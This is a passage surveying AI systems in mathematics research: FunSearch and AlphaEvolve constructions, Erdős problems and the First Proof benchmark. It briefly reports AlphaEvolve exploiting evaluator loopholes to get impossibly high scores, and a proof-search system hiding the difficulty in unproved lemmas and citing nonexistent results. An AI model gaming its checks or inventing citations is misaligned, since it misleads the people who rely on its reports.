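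The FunSearch team's skeleton builds a cap set greedily. A priority function gives every point a number, and the program adds points from the highest priority down, skipping any that would complete a line. The model rewrites only the priority function, which at first gives every point the same number. If the program breaks ties in list order, this starting version selects exactly the 2ⁿ points with no coordinate equal to 2, as in the example. In dimension 8, that is 256 of the 6,561 points.

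Before FunSearch, the largest known cap set in dimension 8 had 496 points, according to *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024). FunSearch found one with 512 points, but in only four of 140 runs. At that rate, a researcher would need about 24 runs for an even chance of finding one that large.

Dawson, Shuvaev and Voloch (2025), in *Greedy capsets*, pointed out that FunSearch considered only programs that start with an empty set and add points. They studied the reverse procedure, which starts with every point and removes those on the most remaining lines. People chose FunSearch's skeleton, and that choice affected which cap sets a short program could describe. It did not exclude any cap set, since a priority function can rank the members of a given set first.

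FunSearch also improved the lower bound on how fast the largest cap sets grow with dimension. Joining every list in one cap set to every list in another gives a cap set in a higher dimension, so a cap set of size c in dimension n guarantees a growth rate of at least c^(1/n). The 512 points give only 2.181 this way. Yves Edel's 2004 method gives better rates by combining small cap sets according to a pattern called an admissible set. FunSearch searched for larger admissible sets, and the first one it found raised the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184.

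The researchers then read the program and saw that it treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three. They confirmed that rotating the entries within any group left the admissible set unchanged. They restricted the next search to sets with this kind of symmetry, which made much higher dimensions manageable, and raised the lower bound to 2.2202. The best upper bound is about 2.756. Most of the improvement came after people noticed a pattern in the program and changed what FunSearch was searching for.

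### Multiplying matrices with AlphaEvolve

The usual way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 matrix whose entries are 2 × 2 blocks, so using his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reported a method that needs 48 for matrices of complex numbers. AlphaEvolve also beat the best known count for 13 other combinations of matrix sizes.

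The 4 × 4 record excludes a 47-multiplication method found by an earlier DeepMind system, which works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. It also excludes other methods that use fewer than 49 multiplications but cannot be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. When applied repeatedly, the new method takes on the order of n^2.79 operations for n × n matrices, compared with n^2.81 for Strassen's. Theoretical methods with much smaller exponents already existed.

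Each method of this type is a list of products. Each product is a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix times a weighted sum of entries from the second, and each entry of the answer is a weighted sum of these products. Finding a method means finding weights that make all these formulas exact.

AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that searches for the weights, rather than outputting the weights directly. It started with a standard program that adjusts the weights gradually to reduce the error. After 15 rounds of changes, the program added random noise in several places and penalised weights that were far from whole or half numbers. Both techniques are familiar in numerical optimisation, so the program looks like a recombination of known ideas, even though it found a method that improved the record.

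### The study of 67 problems

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), including the Fields medalist Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, some of them already solved. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in eight. Some of the results it matched cannot be improved, so a match is not necessarily a failure. The improvements were small. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta that an expert in the relevant area might have found any one of them in a few months, while the team took a day or two for each.

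The team used AlphaEvolve in two ways. In "search mode", each program is a search procedure with a fixed time limit, say 100 seconds, in which it tries to improve the best object found so far. One call to the model can then lead to millions of trials that each take little compute. In "generalizer mode", the program must construct an object for any size n, and the evaluator averages its performance over many sizes. This is harder, but the results are more likely to show a pattern that people can prove.

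Flaws in the evaluator caused trouble from the first problem the team tried, which was to determine how strongly a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself. The evaluator estimated the overlap numerically, and AlphaEvolve always ended up with highly irregular functions for which the estimate was wrong and the score impossibly high. On related problems, the team allowed only step functions, which are constant on each of a fixed number of equal intervals. A program can compute their overlaps exactly, and with this restriction AlphaEvolve improved several records. Similar loopholes appeared when an evaluator checked a condition, such as a function being positive, at only some of the points where it had to hold.

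The cap set evaluator has no such weakness, because it checks a finite list of whole numbers exactly. Problems involving continuous quantities need more care. The kissing number, for example, is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The team fixed the number of outer spheres and scored each arrangement by its total overlap, which measures how close it is to a valid one. Rounding errors kept the total from reaching exactly zero, so the score alone could not prove that a valid arrangement existed. The proof also needed a mathematical argument that an arrangement with less than about 10⁻²⁰ of overlap can be turned into one with none.

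### What the experts supplied

People chose every problem and wrote every evaluator. For the matrix problem, they also supplied the starting program, had the evaluator round the weights before checking them, and used the prompt to ask for weights close to whole numbers. Novikov and colleagues added their own ideas to the starting program for some matrix sizes, but not for the 4 × 4 case.

Georgiev and colleagues usually needed at most a few hours to set up a problem, but Bäuerle and colleagues observed experts who spent many months refining their goals and scores. Much of the difference is probably because Georgiev's team mostly chose problems from the literature that already had a quantity to improve.

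Georgiev and colleagues also compared runs with and without hints. In all three problems below, a smaller result is better.

| Problem | Without the hint | Hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikodym sets in a plane of q² points, where q is the square of a prime | q² − O(q log q) points | Sets of about q² − q^(3/2) points exist | q² − q^(3/2) + O(q log q) points |
| Difference bases | No improvement on 2.6571 | Code for Singer difference sets, a classical construction | 2.6390 |
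| Kakeya needle problem, with one program for every n | Larger area than a construction by Uri Keich when n is large | Keich's construction as a starting point | A variant that also works when n is not a power of 2 |

A Nikodym set is a set of points such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. O(q log q) means at most a constant times q log q. For q = 10,201, q^(3/2) is about 1,030,000 and q log q is about 94,000, so the hint made a large difference. It gave AlphaEvolve only a size to aim for and no method for reaching it.

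The researchers gave AlphaEvolve a much bigger hint for difference bases. A difference base for n is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n, and its score is the square of its size divided by n. The set {0, 1, 4, 6} has differences 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, so it works for n = 6 and scores 16/6 ≈ 2.667. The previous record used 128 numbers to cover every difference up to 6,166, for a score of 2.6571. AlphaEvolve beat it only after the researchers supplied code for a classical construction, so they contributed the approach and arguably the decisive step.

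In the Kakeya problem, the goal is to arrange n thin triangles pointing in different directions so that they cover as little total area as possible. In search mode, AlphaEvolve beat Keich's arrangement for particular values of n within one or two hours, without any hint. The hint mattered when the team wanted a readable rule that worked for every n. The new rule still did noticeably worse just above each power of 2, and AlphaEvolve reduced this problem only after the researchers pointed it out in another prompt.

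Georgiev and colleagues also report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the particular problem. These comparisons are informal, since the team did not say how many times it repeated each run with and without the hint, and results vary from run to run. The difference-base result is still persuasive, because the hint was a specific construction whose code AlphaEvolve used.

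### Which records still stand

| Quantity | Earlier record | FunSearch or AlphaEvolve | Best known in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cap set in dimension 8 | 496 | 512 | 512 |
| Growth rate of cap sets | 2.2180 | 2.2202 | 2.2292 |
| Multiplications for 4 × 4 complex matrices | 49 | 48 | 48 |
| Kissing number in dimension 11 | 592 | 593 | 604 |

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* that the kissing number record rose to 604 through EinsteinArena, a platform where AI agents post solutions and build on each other's. Their own system, Qiushi Engine, set records in 19 higher dimensions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

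The 48-multiplication method still holds the record, according to Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic made it more useful by finding a change of coordinates that removes the complex numbers and leaves only fractions (*A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, 2025). They also mention an earlier announcement of a similar result.

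Later work on cap sets shows the limits of this kind of refinement within one framework. *X-evolve* (2025) used another evolutionary system to find a larger admissible set, which raised the lower bound on the growth rate only from 2.2202 to 2.2203. Eric Naslund then announced a bound of 2.22175. Lu (2026), in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, reached 2.2292 by dropping the traditional requirement that the small building blocks of the construction contain no lines. Lu's improvement over Naslund's bound was more than three times as large as FunSearch's over the record that stood in 2023. An evaluator that scores admissible sets could not have led to Lu's result, because the result required a different kind of construction.

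### Whether a new object contains a new idea

The 512-point cap set was new, but it was closer than it first appeared to the Hill cap, a classical cap set of 112 points in dimension 6. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had noticed similarities between the two, and *Large caps in 𝔽₃⁹ and 𝔽₃¹¹* (Holden, 2026) showed exactly how they are related. Holden's construction replaces two of the Hill cap's coordinates with four new ones. Each of the 16 points with zeros in both old coordinates becomes eight points, and each of the other 96 becomes four, for a total of 16 × 8 + 96 × 4 = 512. A change of coordinates then turns the result into FunSearch's set.

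Holden proved that the same construction works for any cap set with a suitable symmetry, and used it to raise the record in dimension 9 from 1,082 to 1,104. Codex, an OpenAI coding tool running GPT-6 Astra, helped with the exploration, the code and the manuscript. FunSearch had found one instance of the construction, but the general version that others can reuse came almost three years later.

For Nikodym sets in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve's construction was useful mainly as a starting point. AlphaEvolve built a promising set from complicated high-degree surfaces, which Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, had difficulty analysing. The researchers replaced these with simpler surfaces and added probabilistic arguments, which gave a better bound than either AlphaEvolve's set or the best previous construction. Tao gave the details in a separate paper.

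For Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, more of the work was automatic. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a general construction, Deep Think proved a formula for its size, and another system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. But the improvements affected only the smaller terms of the formula. In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve's construction was almost the same as one in a published paper. The team had not given AlphaEvolve that paper, but the model's training text may have included it. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas and is probably the wrong tool when a problem needs a deep new insight.

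A result about permutations is harder to fit into that description. The possible orderings of n cards form a network, and any two suitable orderings have an "interval" of other orderings between them. Jordan Ellenberg, Geordie Williamson and three other mathematicians were looking for intervals with a large d-invariant, which measures how complicated an interval is. AlphaEvolve ran overnight and produced about 50 lines of code. Ellenberg noticed that the code reduces to about five lines when n is a power of 2, and the group worked out that the intervals it produces are then enormous hypercubes, the higher-dimensional versions of squares and cubes. Nobody had asked AlphaEvolve to look for hypercubes, and Williamson told Quanta Magazine that the structure had gone unnoticed for 50 years.

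Such cases seem uncommon. The group's paper, *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026), notes that programs evolved for one size of a problem tend to do poorly at others. Here, though, the program contained a general pattern that was new to the field, so it is reasonable to credit AlphaEvolve with finding it. But the evaluator measured only the d-invariant, and it took mathematicians who knew the subject to recognise that the hypercubes were the more interesting discovery.

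## The Erdős problems, from finding old proofs to finding new ones

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems, mostly in number theory, graph theory and combinatorics (the study of counting and arranging finite collections). He spread them across more than a thousand papers and many letters, and often offered a cash prize, from $10 to several thousand dollars. Specialists have worked on some for decades, while others went almost unread. Most require a proof rather than an object that a program could score, so an evaluator like AlphaEvolve's is of little use.

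### What "open" means in the database

In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, put a couple of hundred of the problems on a public website. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he had found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved. By August 2026 the site listed 565 problems as solved and 652 as open.

"Open" means only that Bloom and the site's users know of no solution. A paper may settle a problem without mentioning Erdős, and few people search the literature for the answer to an obscure question. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems changed from open to solved, in some cases because someone had rediscovered an old proof. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that Gemini found a solution to problem 1089 in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, whose author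 apparently hadn't realised that the remark solved the problem.

Erdős also stated some problems loosely, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. A proof can therefore solve a problem as worded on the site without answering the question Erdős had in mind.

### Old proofs announced as new

In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, thought problem 339 looked too easy to be open and asked ChatGPT about it. The model replied with a reference to an existing solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had joined OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

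Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The ten were almost certainly problem 339 and the nine others. According to MyAINews, the solutions were already in the literature. GPT-5 had done a good literature search, which the post described as mathematical discovery.

That error was easy to correct because the model had supplied references. Such an error is harder to notice when a model outputs a complete proof and cites nothing. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with an amateur named Liam Price, posted a proof of this kind for problem 333. Barreto believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto, who had now made this mistake twice,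 asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

Problem 397 had a similar history. GPT-5.2 Pro was producing proofs of several Erdős problems at the time, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) mentions that this one had appeared in China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

A Lean check cannot catch such mistakes, and nobody can tell from the proof itself whether the model worked it out or recalled it from its training text. If the model worked it out, the proof was new to the system, though not to the field. Many cases fall in between. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) follows Terence Tao in describing a spectrum from reproducing a published solution to recombining known techniques in ways that count as legitimate research.

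Problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others, was closer to original research. Barreto and Price obtained a proof from GPT-5.2 Pro in the first days of January 2026, and Barreto used Aristotle, a program from the startup Harmonic, to check it in Lean. Nobody found an earlier solution. Tao called the result a milestone, but noted that the model had received some feedback on a first attempt and that similar results with similar proofs already existed.

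Barreto and Price contributed the wording of the prompts, not any mathematics. They had noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved, so they made problems seem easier than they were.

### Problem 1196

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no number in it divides another. The primes form a primitive set, and so does {2, 5, 9, 21}. Erdős measured the size of such a set A by adding up a weight for each member, using natural logarithms:

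f(A) = Σ 1 / (a log a)

For {2, 5, 9, 21} the sum is about 0.91, and for the set of all primes it is about 1.637. Jared Duker Lichtman, now at Stanford University, proved in a 2023 paper that no primitive set has a larger sum than the primes (leaving aside the set {1}, whose weight is undefined).

In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every number in the set is larger than some x, then f(A) is at most 1 plus an error that shrinks to zero as x grows. A limit below 1 is impossible, because the numbers with exactly k prime factors, counting repeats, form a primitive set whose members are all at least 2ᵏ, and the sum for that set approaches 1 as k grows. The best upper limit anyone had proved, also by Lichtman, was about 1.399.

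In April 2026 Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of the problem, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). The model found a proof in about 80 minutes and wrote it up in another 30, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reported. The conjecture was true, with an error of at most a constant divided by log x.

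Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, explain the idea using a random process. Let Λ(q) be log p if q is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. This is the von Mangoldt function, and textbooks prove that its values over the divisors of n add up to log n:

Σ Λ(q) = log n, summed over all q that divide n

The numbers Λ(q) / log n therefore add up to 1 and can serve as probabilities. A random process starts at n, divides by q with that probability, and repeats until it reaches 1. From 12, for example, the process moves to 6 with probability 0.28, to 4 with probability 0.44 and to 3 with probability 0.28.

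Every number in the resulting chain divides the one before it, so the chain can contain at most one member of a primitive set. The probabilities that it visits each member therefore add up to at most 1. If the chain visits each large number a with probability close to 1 / (a log a), these probabilities are nearly the weights in f(A), so f(A) is at most slightly more than 1.

The neatest version of the proof runs the chain upwards from 1, multiplying at each step. It visits n with probability

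(1 / (n log n)) · (1 − 2γ / log n + smaller terms)

where γ is about 0.577. For sets of numbers above x, this gives f(A) ≤ 1 + 2γ / log x + smaller terms. People worked out this version after reading the model's proof.

Specialists had used a different chain without describing it as one. Arguments going back to Erdős's 1935 paper amount to dividing by the largest prime factor each time, so that 12 always leads to 4, then 2, then 1. This chain gives an upper limit of e^γ, about 1.781. The same limit holds for a wider class of sets, and it cannot be improved for that class, so an argument that relied on this chain alone could never reach 1. Lichtman needed further ideas to reach 1.399, which is e^γ multiplied by π/4. Nobody had thought of the old argument as a choice of chain, so specialists had no obvious reason to try another.

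Castelvecchi (2026) gives a slightly different account in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* In this account, earlier attempts began by rephrasing the problem in terms of probability, but GPT kept the original wording. Tao saw that its solution still implicitly linked whole numbers with probability. Lichtman compared the proof to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention".

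The proof recombines known ideas. The formula for log n is standard, and David Lubell had used random chains in 1966, the year of the conjecture, to prove a theorem about families of sets in which no set contains another. Alexeev and colleagues also point out that a general duality theorem guarantees a suitable random chain for any true bound of this kind, though it was surprising that such a simple one was enough. The recombination is still valuable, and Tao wrote that the connection would be a "meaningful contribution" to the study of how integers are built from primes, well beyond this one problem.

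Experts did a great deal afterwards. Price could not verify the proof himself, so Barreto helped him find mathematicians who could, and had the proof certified in Lean with software from the startup Math Inc. Eight people, including Price, Barreto, Lichtman and Tao, then turned the proof into a general method. They used it to prove another conjecture from 1966 (problem 1217), give a shorter proof of Lichtman's theorem about the primes, and prove a corrected form of a conjecture by William Banks and Greg Martin that had been a unifying goal of the subject.

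According to their paper, GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first proofs for problems 1196 and 1217 in autonomous runs. The model also helped with the shorter proof of Lichtman's theorem, but people supplied the chain and suggested two of the key estimates. The human authors wrote and reviewed all the final proofs, using the model's proofs as starting points where convenient.

### The unit distance conjecture

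The other result Physics World reported that month was the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May. The 1946 problem is to place n points in the plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart.

Placing n points one unit apart in a line gives n − 1 pairs at unit distance. A square grid gives about 2n, since most points have four nearest neighbours and each pair is shared by two points. Erdős did better by using a longer distance in the grid as the unit. For example, 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these into unit distances and gives about 8n pairs.

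Numbers with more representations as a sum of two squares give more pairs but need larger grids. The best choice gives n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The exponent slowly falls towards 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of points can avoid this. The best known upper bound on the number of pairs, from 1984, is of order n^(4/3).

Each grid point (a, b) corresponds to the Gaussian integer a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. Among the Gaussian integers, 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 into (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Taking one factor from each pair gives products such as (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, which are two of the 16 steps of length √65. Each further prime that splits adds another choice between two factors, which doubles the number of steps.

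Erdős kept the Gaussian integers and used more and more primes. OpenAI's model kept a fixed set of primes and used ever larger number systems. These systems are number fields, which mathematicians build by adding the roots of a polynomial to the ordinary fractions. In a field of degree 2f, a single prime can split into f pairs of factors, so one prime provides more and more choices as f grows. Alon, Bloom and colleagues, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, give a simplified version of the proof that needs only one such prime, for example 101:

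1. Choose k factors from each of the f pairs, allowing repeats. Each pair allows k + 1 selections, so there are (k + 1)ᶠ in total.
2. The factors are "ideals", which need not correspond to actual numbers. Sort the selections into h classes, where h is the field's class number. Comparing selections within the largest class produces at least (k + 1)ᶠ / h actual numbers of absolute value 1.
3. Each number in the field has f complex coordinates. Take a set of evenly spaced numbers whose coordinates all lie within a fixed radius, and plot only one coordinate of each. Adding one of the numbers from step 2 moves a point by exactly one unit.
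4. Count the pairs. The set has at most Bᶠ points, and each has on average at least cᶠ others at unit distance, where B and c are constants and c is greater than 1.

With n points there are then at least ½ n^(1 + log c / log B) pairs. If c were 2 and B were a million, the exponent would be about 1.05. The exponent no longer falls towards 1 as n grows, so the conjecture is false.

Step 4 works only if h does not grow too fast. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in 1964 that infinite towers of suitable fields exist, in which h is at most Cᶠ for a fixed C, and a large enough k overcomes C. A large k also makes B enormous, and the exponent in the simplified proof exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, another of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, raised the excess to 0.014.

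The proof therefore joins discrete geometry to algebraic number theory. Alon and colleagues trace its main ideas to earlier work, including a counting argument by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh and a method by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna for controlling how primes split in towers of fields. They describe letting the degree of the fields grow without limit as a new ingredient, although others had used such sequences of fields in coding theory and sphere packing.

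Sawin explains why number theorists might have given up on this route. The natural first step is to replace the Gaussian integers with another fixed field, but every choice gives exactly the same main estimate as Erdős's, so nothing suggests that a higher degree would help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to construct a counterexample and thought of increasing the degree, but he considered this "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. Most other people were trying to prove the conjecture.

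The nine judged the proof's originality differently. Arul Shankar thought it showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Tim Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. But he suspected that an expert would have needed only a few hints to find the proof: to look for a counterexample, to generalise the best known construction, and to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. He guessed that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related Erdős conjecture would have needed many more hints.

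Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same group of experts could have found a counterexample a month earlier if someone had asked them to look for one, though she adds that nobody had any reason to assemble the group. Her estimate is plausible, but it assumes that someone has already given the experts Gowers's first hint, which was to look for a counterexample. Gowers thought that hint was unusually valuable because almost everyone believed the conjecture.

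No outside expert guided the search. OpenAI was testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems, and the model produced this proof in one attempt. People then used Codex to improve the exposition, and outside mathematicians checked and simplified the argument. Wood objected that the model's paper did not properly cite the earlier work, which was presumably in the model's training data. Quanta Magazine reports that four mathematicians, including Bloom, later used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

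### Nine of 353 problems

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports failures along with successes. The team at Google DeepMind ran the same system on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers had translated into Lean.

The system gives subagents a Lean file with a gap where the proof should be. Each subagent, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, edits the file, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. It can send smaller gaps to AlphaProof, DeepMind's specialised theorem prover. The subagents also share a database of partial proofs. Lean doesn't score partial proofs, so Tsoukalas and colleagues use a cheaper model to rank them for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The system converts these rankings into Elo ratings, like those used in chess, and uses them to decide which proofs to develop.

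It proved nine of the 353 statements, or 2.5 percent. One of them concerned problem 125, which dates from 1996 and is about the sums of two numbers, one whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and one whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question was whether these sums make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to any limit, however large. The system proved that they do not, using places where a power of 3 is close to a power of 4.

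Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements belong to seven problems, only four of which the system unambiguously resolved. For problem 138 it proved only a variant, and the answer to part of problem 741 depends on which definition of density Erdős intended.

The team also tried 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which Gemini had translated into Lean. To guard against mistranslation, the system first had to prove that each Lean definition gave the right opening terms of the sequence. It proved 44 conjectures, or 9 percent, that people then confirmed as correctly translated and previously unproved.

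Surprisingly, a much simpler agent with only Gemini and Lean, and without AlphaProof or a shared database, also proved all nine Erdős statements when given 100 independent attempts per problem. It cost two to five times as much as the full system on problems 125 and 138, but about half as much on the others. Versions of the simple agent with smaller Gemini models proved none of the nine. The language model therefore seems to have mattered more than the rest of the system. However, the comparison included only statements that the full system had already proved, so it is unknown whether the simple agent would have proved some of the other 344.

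*OEIS Open* (2026) later used a similarly simple design on the 492 sequence conjectures. Adamczewski and Bloom report that adding subagents or an offline library of papers did not change its accuracy there.

When the full system failed on an Erdős problem, it often put the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the problem, even when prompted not to. It also relied on nonexistent lemmas that it described as established results. Lean rejected these attempts, but a reader might have believed them in an ordinary written proof.

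Each successful proof cost a few hundred dollars, but Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that this figure excludes failed attempts. If each of the 353 attempts had cost $300, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each statement proved.

### Successes without a denominator

Most announcements give no such totals. Tao complained in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians that "successes are announced and failures are not". If a model has a 0.5 percent chance of solving each of the 652 open Erdős problems and tries them all, it will solve about three. Someone who reads only about those three will overestimate the model's chances on the next problem. The number of failed attempts does not affect whether the proofs are valid or new.

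| Run | Attempted | Solved | What affects the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, January 2026 | 700 problems | 4 | Found old solutions to 9 more |
| DeepMind's formal search, Erdős problems | 353 statements | 9 | Includes variants and parts of problems |
| DeepMind's formal search, OEIS | 492 conjectures | 44 | Importance of the conjectures uncertain |
| GPT-6 Astra, *FrontierMath Erdős* | 68 problems | 2 | Chosen for difficulty and interest |
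| GPT-5.4 Pro on problem 1196 | Unknown | 1 | Price and Barreto tried problems in batches |
| OpenAI's model on unit distances | Unknown | 1 | Size of the test collection not announced |

The problems differ too much for these rates to serve as a ranking. The Aletheia study also shows why it matters to separate retrieval from proof. Counting all 13 answers as discoveries would more than triple the number of new solutions.

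The same caution applies to running totals. In February 2026 Scientific American reported, based on a list that Tao had started, that AI tools had helped reclassify about 100 Erdős problems as solved since October, mostly through literature searches. The database's August total of 565 solved problems also includes all the human proofs. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), which surveys papers on open problems solved with AI, warns against treating its list as a definitive count.

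The problems that models solve are also a biased sample. Bloom writes that many of them were obscure and could be solved with small changes to well-known techniques. He makes exceptions for the unit distance conjecture and problems 146 and 183, which were all famous and already had many published partial results.

Adamczewski and Bloom designed *FrontierMath Erdős* to avoid most of these difficulties. Bloom chose 68 open problems whose solutions would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five models each had one attempt at every problem, with no human help and a limit of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 percent), and the other four models solved none. The scores may understate the models' ability, because a model could find a correct argument but reach the $300 limit before it finished writing the proof in Lean.

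## First Proof and its research questions with unpublished answers

Besides unreported failures, Adamczewski and Bloom mention two weaknesses that Tao found in the evidence on AI mathematics. A solution may draw on existing literature, and mathematicians may have guided the model to an unknown extent. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians began a project called First Proof, which tried to address both problems.

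### The February test

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posed ten questions from their own research, in fields from symplectic geometry to numerical linear algebra. They had an unpublished answer to each, with a proof of about five pages or less. Most of the questions came from lemmas, small results on the way to a larger theorem. The team posted the answers in encrypted form, then released readable versions on 13 February, eight days after posting the questions.

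Anyone could enter with any system, and the systems could search the web. The organisers wanted the systems to produce proofs without any mathematical ideas from people, not even help in isolating the core of the problem. They also asked entrants to share complete transcripts.

A model could not recall or look up these answers, because they had never appeared online, in a talk or anywhere else in public. A human helper could not pass on the official solution either, and would have had to make progress on a research problem in eight days, which is hard but possible for a specialist. The organisers did not run the systems, so the rule against guidance depended on the entrants' honesty.

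The First Proof team tried about 20 candidate questions on Google and OpenAI models and rejected any for which a model revealed an existing answer. This screening could not rule out a published proof of a similar theorem. It also exposed the questions to the companies, since Google kept the chats for three days and OpenAI kept them for 30.

People can also help without contributing any mathematics. An expert can raise the chance of success, just as an automatic checker does, by writing only "try again" after each wrong proof or by picking the best of several attempts. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) interpreted the rules as allowing experts to choose among attempts, but thought this offered "a potentially huge performance advantage" unrelated to the system's ability.

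### What Aletheia and OpenAI's model solved

Aletheia, the Google DeepMind system, has three subagents. One writes a solution, another checks it for errors and a third revises it, until the checker approves the solution or the system reaches a limit. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, found that a separate check helps a model notice flaws that it overlooked while writing. Aletheia can also report that it has failed to solve a problem. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60 percent but got more than 82 percent of those right.

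For First Proof, the Google team gave Aletheia the questions unchanged and did not intervene while it worked. They ran two versions, based on different Gemini models. Both offered solutions to the same six problems and none to the other four. By the majority opinion of the experts consulted, one version solved four problems and the other five. The team picked the better solution to each problem, which brought the total to six (Problems 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10).

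The experts were divided only on Problem 8, where five accepted the solution and two did not. None found an error, but most thought parts of the argument were vague. They disagreed about whether the solution met the team's standard of "publishable after minor revisions".

OpenAI attempted all ten problems, mostly with a model that was still in training. The Sociable reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought at least six solutions (2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) had a high chance of being correct. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company later lowered the count to at least five, because one proof it had been confident about turned out to be wrong. OpenAI described its human supervision as limited, but its researchers sometimes prompted the model to try again. Pachocki conceded that the methodology "leaves a lot to be desired".

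Aletheia's results are better evidence of what a system can do unaided, because people intervened only to judge and choose finished solutions. However, Google recruited the judges, and some had ties to the company.

### Two rounds run by the organisers

The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that the organisers found some of the February solutions nearly impossible to check, and that it could be hard to tell how much mathematicians had guided the AI. For the next round, in June, the organisers ran every system themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave each system ten new problems and 24 hours, with no further human input. Two or three referees graded each solution without knowing which system had produced it.

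All the systems had to use publicly available models. The contributors tried their problems beforehand on models whose providers had agreed not to retain the chats. The organisers dropped two problems because a model found a result in the literature that nearly settled them. The models in these trials solved none of the ten remaining problems, so the selection favoured problems that were hard for AI.

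A third round followed in October, with human proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores for wrong answers to encourage systems to give no answer when they could not find a correct one. The table counts June solutions as correct if the organisers judged them essentially flawless or needing only minor revisions. For October, it uses the scores in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) and the models listed on First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) page.

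| Round | System | Main model or models | Correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 |
| June | UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 |
| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Itself | 5 |
| June | Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 |
| October | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | Itself | 7 |
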